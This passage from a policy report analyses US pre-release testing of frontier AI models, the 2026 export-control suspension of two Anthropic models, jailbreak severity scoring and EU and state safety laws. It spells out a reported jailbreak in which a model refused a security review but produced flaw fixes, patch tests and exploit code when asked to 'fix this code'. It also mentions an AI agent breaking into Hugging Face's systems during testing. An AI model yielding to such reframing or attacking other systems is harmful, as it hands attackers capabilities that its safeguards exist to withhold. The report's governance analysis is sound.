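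The government has not explained how all this fits with CAISI's work. The order does not name CAISI. The agencies had to consult the Commerce Department, through NIST, when designing the review, but the NSA director does not have to consult Commerce about the threshold. Reuters nevertheless reports that CAISI plays a role in the administration's framework for testing models before release. Perhaps CAISI runs some of the tests and the NSA decides what the scores mean.

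### A framework nobody can read

The framework was due on 1 August. On 3 August the White House announced that it was final but withheld the document, the testing metrics and the date companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). An official said the agencies had met their deadline and were discussing next steps (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). The framework may not have been final, since SiliconANGLE reported that the administration was about to show a draft to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta.

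The companies were due to see the rules, but the public was not. Hale (2026) reported on 3 September, in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, that the non-profit Protect Democracy had sued federal agencies over the secrecy, amid allegations that the framework could hide corruption. A week later the framework was still unpublished, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The administration and Protect Democracy reached an agreement that month, but in early November the Office of the National Cyber Director declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

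There is very little evidence of how agencies have used the framework since August. They do not seem to have publicly named any covered frontier models or trusted partners, or said how many developers have taken part. The review may be working without publicity, or hardly anyone may be using it.

Before the framework was ready, the White House told OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, according to SiliconANGLE. This is the clearest sign of the government's influence on a release.

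Since then the White House has put its public effort into the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed on 29 September. Mascellino lists four commitments: internal controls on frontier models, a company team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by a committee of the board. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

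In December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The accord could still lead to useful tests, but the companies will choose and presumably pay the testers, and the accord does not require them to give the government access to a model.

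### Would a developer with something to hide take part?

The Congressional Research Service warns that the June review could miss dangerous models if major developers decline to join, if the criteria for covered models are too narrow, or if the review is too short. Developers that join also risk having sensitive information stolen. Officials may ask probing questions about a model's design, its training data and the results of attacks on its safeguards, and storing the answers makes federal systems a more attractive target for hackers. The order's confidentiality rules offer more protection against careless or dishonest officials than against foreign spies.

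In May, when the administration was still considering a review, Ball and Frazier (2026) wrote in *Kicking the Tires* that they expected leading developers to agree anyway. No company wants to be blamed for a wave of cyberattacks after bypassing federal testing. They imagine a developer that releases a strong hacking model days before the November elections, and politicians who then claim someone used it to tamper with the results. A short test beforehand would make such claims less plausible. Ball and Frazier also think a voluntary system is the best way for developers to avoid a compulsory one.

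CAISI's five agreements suggest that Ball and Frazier were largely right about the biggest companies. But the argument about reputation works only if people can find out who took part. Because the framework is secret, a journalist would struggle to discover that a developer had skipped the review, or had completed it and ignored a warning. The threat of compulsion is also weaker than it looks. Ball and Frazier themselves think the president lacks the power to impose testing, so the threat would have to come from Congress.

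### The NSA's two roles

The order doesn't publicly define a covered frontier model. There are decent reasons to keep the tests secret, since detailed results could show attackers which methods work, and developers who had seen the questions could train a model to do well or badly on them. These reasons apply less to the threshold for covering a model, and hardly at all to the review procedure. The government could, without helping hackers, publish how long a review takes and how a developer can dispute a result. Ball and Frazier had imagined a much more open system, in which CAISI would draw its conclusions from publicly disclosed evaluations.

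The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. The order clearly gives the director the decision on the threshold. It is not entirely clear who decides whether a particular model passes, because the order says only that developers may engage "the Federal Government" on that question. If the Federation's reading is right, the NSA could mistakenly set a threshold above the highest score a test allows, and outsiders would never know. The Federation proposes bringing in federally funded research centres as independent assessors.

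In the NSA's defence, it knows more than almost anyone about how skilled attackers work, and its director has to consult other officials. Setting the threshold too low would also do little harm, because a covered model gets only an invitation to a voluntary review, and the worst result is some unnecessary testing. But if the threshold is too high, a dangerous model could reach the public without this review. The NSA may also have its own use for a model that finds unknown flaws in software, as its work includes breaking into foreign networks.

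The lack of public criteria for trusted partners is harder to defend. Early access is valuable because a bank can repair its systems before its competitors, and a security company can build products around the new model. Without criteria, a company that the government turns away can't tell whether it was unqualified or just unpopular. Developers also help choose the partners, and may favour their best customers. The Federation wants NIST to consult the NSA and CISA and publish criteria based on what an organisation does. This would cost little and reveal nothing about the tests.

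### Who pays?

The order provides no money beyond existing appropriations, and the Congressional Research Service finds it unclear how agencies will pay for the new work, including a planned clearinghouse for software flaws. It is also unclear which organisations should do technical jobs such as building the benchmark.

The NSA may be able to absorb the cost because it already has security experts, computers and secure buildings, but this is difficult to check because its budget is classified. If CAISI had to do the work instead, its $10 million would not cover much of it. A classified benchmark will probably stop being useful over time, as UK AISI's Zero Energy did, so the government needs a budget to keep replacing it.

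### Could the president make testing compulsory?

Ball and Frazier think existing law probably doesn't allow the US government to set up a system for reviewing American companies' models. They consider three statutes and quickly dismiss two, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Communications Act of 1934, because they think courts would be unlikely to accept the stretched readings needed to authorize such a system.

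The Defense Production Act, which President Biden used in 2023, is a more serious candidate. Ball and Frazier go through its main parts:

- Title I lets the president require companies to accept and prioritise contracts that national defence needs.
- Title III lets the president encourage the production of critical goods with grants and loan guarantees.
- Title VII, a collection of supporting provisions, lets the government gather information from industry, among other things.

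Only Title VII comes close, and the government normally uses it to take testimony or to inspect a company's books, records and property, for instance to look for weak points in military supply chains. Ball and Frazier argue that making a company hand over an AI model does not fit these uses. Biden's order had a somewhat stronger legal basis on this point because it demanded safety-test results, which look more like ordinary company records than a working model does.

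Their alternative uses powers that agencies already have, so it would not require a new law or a strained reading of an existing one. A developer would voluntarily let CAISI test a model two or three weeks before general release. If CAISI found that the model threatened important systems, it would tell CISA, which could then draw on the Cyber Response and Recovery Fund to help public bodies and private companies look for weaknesses and protect their networks.

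The plan's extra help would be available only if CISA's director judged that a "specific significant incident is likely to occur imminently". Ball and Frazier think that the mass release of a model with skills like those of Mythos Preview would probably qualify. That seems doubtful, because such a release makes attacks more likely almost everywhere but does not point to any specific one. If the release didn't meet the requirement for a specific incident, CAISI could still warn people, but many of them couldn't afford to do much about it.

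The June order adopted the voluntary approach but changed most of the details. It put the NSA in charge, made the tests secret and tied their timing to a model's release to trusted partners.

Ball and Frazier's view of the law is a prediction about how courts would rule, and they admit that the question is hard to assess until the administration names the statute it would rely on. Even without a general power to require testing, the president still has some power over developers. In June 2026, less than two weeks after Trump signed the order, the administration used export controls to make Anthropic suspend models it had already released. Developers would have remembered this when they considered the voluntary framework in August.

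## What happened when the US suspended a released model?

In June 2026, a US order forced Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client note, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the order the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model. Most of the public facts come from Anthropic, which was preparing to list its shares and had a strong incentive to play the problem down.

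| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Weeks before launch | US and UK government testers attack Fable 5's safeguards |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a few defenders |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive tells the Treasury secretary about a jailbreak |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department imposes export controls, and Anthropic takes both models offline |
| 26 June | Commerce lets listed organisations use Mythos 5 again |
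| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 to the public |

### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that the US government, UK AISI, private testers and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful tasks. However, *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, points out that Anthropic's own model card reported a jailbreak by UK AISI. UK AISI had it working on single exchanges within hours and on longer tasks within days.

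In Axios's *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic says the company told the government the launch date several times and the government did not object. CEPA, a think tank, goes further and describes the model as "reviewed and cleared". But the government had no formal procedure for clearing a model, so its failure to object was not much of a guarantee.

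Amazon's researchers found their jailbreak within days of the launch, and Amazon told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about another matter. The officials referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Axios reports that at least five other companies also called officials.

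Accounts of the next day differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and did not explain the threat. The formal letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and the models were offline by about 10 p.m.

### Why Americans lost access too

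In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). US export rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Giving access to a French engineer in Chicago would count as an export to France, unless she was a permanent US resident.

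Because the order took effect at once and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, the company cut off everyone. Checking passports at login would not have been enough, because companies build these models into coding tools, sales systems and autonomous agents. Greenberg Traurig notes that a foreign employee could reach a controlled model through any of them. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign staff, who may have included some of the people best able to fix the problem.

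### A tool for stopping chip shipments

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) privately tells a single company that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction. BIS can send one without publishing a draft rule or inviting comments. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China.

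The letters also do not need the agreement of other departments. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that this letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not have to, according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments would have a say in an ordinary licence application.

The letter to Anthropic was unusual mainly in its scope. It covered nearly everyone outside the United States and many people inside it, rather than a few suspicious buyers. Lutnick cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia, China and Venezuela, but Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that he did not explain what military-intelligence use the models would serve. These letters are normally secret, which matters less when they affect only a chipmaker and its customer. This time a great many people lost access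 to a product, and they had to rely on Anthropic's description of the letter until Bloomberg published it on 16 June.

It is also doubtful that using a model counts as an export. The user receives answers but never the weights or source code, and BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Commerce could reply that a rival can collect enough answers to train an imitation, a practice called distillation that Anthropic itself has complained about. That reply is unpersuasive, according to Harvard Law Review, because the deemed-export rule exempts finished programs even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct source code from them.

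The law professor Alan Rozenshtein is somewhat more sympathetic to the government in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). He finds the legal framework at least plausible, because a model's answers might themselves be controlled "technology" if they contain information needed for cyberattack tools. A ban on all foreign use would then depend on whether Anthropic's filters stopped such answers. He also notes that the House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law fell short. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never settle the question.

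### What did Amazon's researchers find?

Amazon does not seem to have published the report. The fullest description comes from Katie Moussouris, a security expert on a Commerce Department advisory committee, whom Anthropic asked to review the report. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused when they asked it to "review the code for security issues", but complied when they then asked it to "fix this code". After several manual steps, they had scripts that tested the patches.

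An attacker could use the same request to look for targets. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. That fits Moussouris's description fairly well, because a good way to test a patch is to try the attack it should stop. She considers all this ordinary defensive work.

Anthropic then gave the same problems to other models. It says many weaker ones, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. All eight models it tested, even Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5, reproduced the exploit demonstration. Anthropic's post doesn't give the prompts or the number of attempts, so outsiders can't tell how much help the models had.

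Even if the comparison was fair, it shows only that these particular results were harmless, because the flaws were easy enough for weaker models to find. It would be dangerous if an attacker pasted in much harder code, asked Fable 5 to fix it, and got back a flaw that no other public model could have found. Anthropic says it designed its filters to block that kind of discovery, but nobody seems to have published a test of "fix this code" on difficult software.

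The government's case may have rested on this possibility. An official told Axios that the administration didn't consider other models a national security threat because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. On that view, the risk that a way around the safeguards might lead to a far more capable model matters more than the fact that Haiku could do what the researchers made Fable 5 do. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that some observers thought Anthropic had invited this reaction by advertising how dangerous Mythos was.

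Officials have published little to support their account. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei refused and the government acted reluctantly (reported in Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026)). Sacks also said that the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" operable, which is hard to reconcile with Moussouris's description.

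Kessler told the House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation, and named CAISI as the body that assesses models. Yet Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI may have reached that view only after the order, but if it already thought so on 12 June, it is unclear whose evaluation Commerce relied on.

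An Amazon spokesperson told reporters that governments often seek the company's advice on security risks and that it does not share the details. Sources familiar with the company told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy had also raised concerns about every developer's frontier models, not just Anthropic's. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had little financial reason to exaggerate.

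The jailbreak doesn't explain why Commerce stopped Mythos 5 too, since that product already had its cyber safeguards off. One possible explanation is concern about who was getting access. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that officials had approved a list of 111 organisations for an earlier Mythos model, after which Anthropic told them it had added about 50 more. The additions included a South Korean telecoms company the administration suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a telecoms firm when asked, but the NSA was reportedly pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 launched.

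Others suspected the administration of holding a grudge. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose, and the administration had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Sacks denied any connection. The quick settlement gives his denial some support, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's public celebration of the order makes it less convincing.

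### Scoring a jailbreak

Nobody had an agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak was. In early July Anthropic published a draft scale, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, that runs from CJS-0 (no real severity) to CJS-4 (critical). CJS stands for Cyber Jailbreak Severity, and each level is meant to be several times worse than the one below. A scorer adds up points for four things:

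- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available.
- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on. A technique that works on only one flaw scores zero.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

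If capability gain is zero, the jailbreak gets CJS-0, whatever its other scores. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that helped someone find the flaw then would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would get CJS-0 today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

The public facts allow a rough score for Amazon's finding:

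| Criterion | Rough score | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero | Thin. Anthropic ran the comparison itself, and only on easy flaws |
| Breadth | Low to medium | Thin. The technique worked on several flaws, but the range of types is not public |
| Ease of weaponization | Medium | Fair. The request was three words long, but the researchers then needed several manual steps |
| Discoverability | High | Good. Anyone might try the phrase, and Moussouris has published it |

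This makes the finding a CJS-0. But if a test on harder code raised the capability gain score to even one, the other three scores would count and the total could rise quickly. The rating therefore depends mostly on a comparison made by the company whose product was at stake.

The draft also lets scorers raise a rating above the calculated level but never lower it. One permitted reason for raising it is that no quick fix exists, and Moussouris thought this behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed". A worried official and a confident developer could follow the same rules and still reach different ratings, though they would at least have known that they disagreed about capability gain.

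In June, CNAS proposed a similar test with one criterion that Anthropic's draft lacks: whether a jailbreak works only in a single exchange or also during long tasks that the model carries out by itself. More usefully, CNAS wants CAISI and the NSA to reproduce each reported jailbreak, try variations and run them against other companies' models. These checks would have supplied the missing evidence about Amazon's technique.

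By November the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' organisation that Meserole directs, had proposed its own system for rating jailbreaks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) compares it to CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws. The Forum's system grades capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble the first three criteria in Anthropic's draft.

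### The price of the fix

To get Fable 5 back on the market, Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* reports 99.9%, a figure that Anthropic's own post does not give. Both figures apply only to this technique.

Anthropic admits that the filter also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but doesn't say how many more. This is in tension with the policy it published days later, which lists fixing simple or already identified flaws as a benign use that its filters should allow. Moussouris complains in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that the organisations most in need of help will mostly never qualify for Mythos and now get a worse Fable.

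Anthropic says that in its tests, Opus 4.8, the weaker model that answers blocked requests, found the same flaws. If so, an attacker who tried Amazon's examples today could still get much the same answers from Opus 4.8. The filter could still be worthwhile if it stops Fable 5 from finding harder flaws, but that would mean the technique was more dangerous than Anthropic claimed.

Anthropic's agreement to add the filter is poor evidence either way, because a company that had just lost its best product would probably have agreed to much more.

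### Speed, notice and appeal

The speed of the order is a real argument for a power like this, since Commerce got both models offline the day after Jassy spoke to Bessent. If "fix this code" had given the public the full abilities of Mythos, a 90-minute deadline would have looked sensible compared with a disastrous month of hearings. No one can know whether the order prevented any attacks. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, and nobody seems to have reported criminals using the technique.

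The government could have acted as quickly with less secrecy. Anthropic says the government had given it only verbal evidence at the time of the order. A page of technical detail would have let Anthropic run its comparison sooner and committed officials to a specific claim that other experts could check. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the controls. Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not read Amazon's report, so their letter is good evidence of how much defenders wanted the models but not of what the researchers found.

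Anthropic chose to negotiate with the department that had sent the letter rather than apply to it for a licence or sue. The terms of the partial restoration on 26 June left the company in a weak position. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved users "at any time". It was unclear how Anthropic had resolved his concerns, so other developers could not learn from the case what they would have to do to get a suspended model restored.

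The suspension also made the testing framework in Trump's June executive order less voluntary in practice. Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has tools to limit the spread of their models if they don't take part. This gives developers a reason to cooperate, but Anthropic had cooperated with government testers before launch and its models were still suspended. A developer might conclude that staying on good terms with the White House matters more than doing well in the tests.

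In July, the research group FAR.AI tried to break the safeguards of four leading models under identical conditions. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards held on GPT-5.6 Sol and on Fable 5, which had its new filter by then, while those on xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro were each broken for under $300. There is no public sign that Commerce sent xAI or Google a similar letter. Grok and Gemini may well be less dangerous without safeguards than Mythos, but the government has not said publicly how capable a model must be before a jailbreak justifies suspending it.

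## What do existing laws require before release?

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, the main US law on frontier models was California's, which required the company to publish a safety framework and a report on the model but did not require the model to pass a test. The European Union requires developers to test their most capable models, and China requires a security assessment before most public chatbots can launch. None of these laws sets a score on a cybersecurity test above which a developer must withhold a model.

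### Which models the EU rules cover

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, has one set of rules for "high-risk" systems in sensitive areas such as hiring, and another for general-purpose models. The strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning roughly those capable enough to cause serious harm across the Union. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model meeting this threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that the model doesn't pose systemic risk, and the Commission can add models that fall below the threshold.

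Computing power is a convenient threshold because developers can estimate it before training, but it is a crude measure of hacking ability. A smaller model trained heavily on security work could be more dangerous than a much larger one without that training. The Commission could add the smaller model to the list, but it might not notice the model in time.

Article 55 of the Act gives the developers of these models four duties:

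- Evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, and document the results.
- Assess and reduce systemic risks.
- Keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.
- Protect the model and the machines it runs on against attack.

The fourth duty is about preventing theft of the model. The model's ability to hack other people's computers comes under the first two.

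Article 55 sets no pass mark for the tests and no date for them, although one of the Act's recitals (explanatory passages at the front) calls for testing particularly before a model first goes on the market. The article doesn't require outside testers either, as Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, so a company can do all the testing itself and still comply.

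### What the Code of Practice adds

Most of the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary 2025 document that developers sign to show how they meet the Act's duties. Its safety and security chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Cyber offence includes making large attacks much easier for beginners and making skilled attackers more destructive, for example by automating the search for flaws and the writing of exploits.

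The Code also addresses some of the ways a cyber test can mislead. Signatories must try about as hard to bring out a model's abilities as a realistic attacker would, with similar tools. Across twenty jurisdictions, Schwab and colleagues found only two documents, including the Code, that mention uplift testing, which measures how much a model helps a person.

Unlike the Act, the Code requires independent external evaluators, with two exceptions. A signatory can do without them if its model is no riskier than one already shown to be safe enough, or if the signatory looked early for qualified evaluators and couldn't find any. The second exception is reasonable if qualified evaluators are scarce, but it also means that a shortage leads to less outside testing rather than a later release.

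Each signatory writes its own criteria for how much risk is acceptable, and should go ahead only if the model meets them. It then sends the AI Office a report with the test results and its reasons for releasing the model. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, but a signatory acting in good faith that provides an interim report can deliver the full one up to 15 business days late. The AI Office may therefore read the full report after the public has started using the model.

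The Code sets specific deadlines for the requirement to report incidents "without undue delay". A signatory has two days to make a first report of a serious and irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, property or the environment.

Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Elon Musk's AI company signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta signed none of it. Meta must still obey the Act but can choose another way to show that it does.

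Signing the Code is also not a complete defence. Schwab and colleagues explain that only compliance with an official European standard creates a legal presumption that a developer has met its duties, and no such standard exists yet for general-purpose models. In 2026 the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, removed the Commission's power to make a code apply to everyone, so the Commission can't simply impose the Code on Meta. The amendments also postponed the rules for high-risk systems, but they didn't change the Article 55 duties or the date from which the Commission could enforce them.

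### What the AI Office can enforce

The European Commission could not punish developers for ignoring these duties until 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began to apply. It can now request information, demand access to a model, issue fines, and require a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model (European Commission, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*). It can also commission independent evaluations with access to source code (Lawfare, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

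None of these strong powers requires a developer to wait for approval. The AI Office also prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", discussions with a developer about its tests and safeguards, and to use its formal powers only when the discussions are not enough.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers, took the requests as a sign that a very cooperative period was ending. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, reports more than 30 recipients but dates the requests to 1 September.

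The EU AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions about agents that had broken into other organisations' systems that summer, including the OpenAI agent that attacked Hugging Face. The Office had judged the documents the companies volunteered to be insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier had already warned that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with particular incidents.

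Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. One likely difficulty is that the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the Hugging Face attack began in a test. However, the exclusion does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, and a developer has continuing duties for any model it already sells. If the exclusion does apply to these incidents, the EU's testing rules do not cover some of the most dangerous moments in testing.

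The AI Office is also small for the job. Soares reports that it had 145 staff in July, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff, subject to the 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that wants early enforcement, argued that the office should concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models, and suggested starting with cyber risk. This seems sensible, but nearly all of those developers are American, and President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies when it announced a fine of €890 million for Google under a different law.

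The Commission has had the new powers for only four months and does not appear to have used them to fine a developer or recall a model, so there is little evidence yet of how it will use them.

### Three US states

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026 (text in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, 2025, and ETO AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) both take effect on 1 January 2027, although some of the Illinois law's main duties do not begin until 2028.

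All three cover models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure. Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", which have annual revenue above $500 million. The main differences are in deadlines, audits and penalties:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Published, and followed | Same | Same, from 2028 |
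| Report on each new model | By release | By release | By release |
| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Registration with the state | No | Yes | Yes, from 2027 |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

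The framework describes how the developer decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what it does about the risk, and how it uses outside evaluators. The report on each model summarises the resulting assessments and describes how much outside evaluators were involved. All three laws allow the developer to redact trade secrets and any information that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security if published.

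Staged access probably counts as release under these laws. A developer "deploys" a model by making it available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model (Illinois also exempts research). Anthropic gave its Project Glasswing partners Mythos Preview to repair their own software, which looks like use. If so, a developer in that position would have to publish its report when the first partners got access, even if public release came months later.

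None of the three laws specifies a test. But a large developer has to follow its own framework, so the state can enforce promises the developer made voluntarily. If a company promises in its framework to test every model on a simulated network, then skips the test to beat a competitor, it has broken the law. It also can't make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

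A decent argument for this approach is that tests go out of date quickly, as Zero Energy did, and a legislature would struggle to keep replacing them. A framework can change as fast as the models do. But a developer can also relax its own limit because it finds it inconvenient, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

### Why many cyberattacks fall outside the state laws

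A framework must address "catastrophic risk", which all three laws define as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers cyberattacks only when the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

The cyber part of SB 53's definition can exclude an attack because a human directed it, even if the attack killed more than 50 hospital patients. For example, it could exclude a case where a criminal used a model to break into a hospital group, chose the targets and corrected the model when it got stuck. The attack would probably count if the criminal gave the model one instruction and then left it to work alone. California's legislature listed AI-enabled hacking among the dangers that justified SB 53, so it may not have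 intended to exclude human-directed attacks. The distinction will matter less as models become more autonomous.

The threshold also leaves out harm that builds up gradually. A thousand extortion attacks that each cost $5 million would do $5 billion of damage without any single incident reaching $1 billion.

SB 53 also defines reportable incidents narrowly. They include harm from a catastrophic risk, theft of a model's weights or loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. OpenAI probably would not have had to report the attack on Hugging Face unless the agent had deceived the company in that way. The EU Code requires developers to report a serious cybersecurity breach even if nobody is hurt. Gomez and colleagues, cited by Schwab and colleagues, compared SB 53 with the AI Act and found that SB 53 has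 no duty to report near-misses and no way to combine related incidents that are individually too small to report.

### Audits, registration and fines

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's requirements, including its own framework, and assesses its internal controls. The auditor doesn't have to test the model, so a developer with a lax framework could pass by following it carefully. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes these as safety audits of frontier models, which is broader than what the statute requires.

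The audit should still catch a company that skips the tests it promised. The auditor gets unredacted documents, must have relevant expertise, and can't have a financial interest in the developer. The developer pays the auditor but can't make the fee depend on the findings. It has 30 days to publish the report with redactions.

New York and Illinois also forbid a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which mainly lists the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts. Neither law lets officials reject the statement because a model is dangerous, so the requirement does not work like a licence. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

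New York's legislature went further in 2025, passing a bill that would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill was not specific enough, and in March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it into line with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The state's financial regulator can still write rules under the amended law, including further reporting requirements, so the law could become more demanding unless Congress overrides it.

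The state fines are small for companies of this size. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue could face a fine of up to $600 million in the EU, compared with $1 million for a first violation in any of the three states. Only the state attorney general can sue for these penalties. Bad publicity may therefore deter developers more than the fines do, but someone would have to read the reports and notice what is missing. California and Illinois help a little by protecting employees who report dangers or violations, but the RAISE Act has no equivalent section.

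### China tests mostly for content

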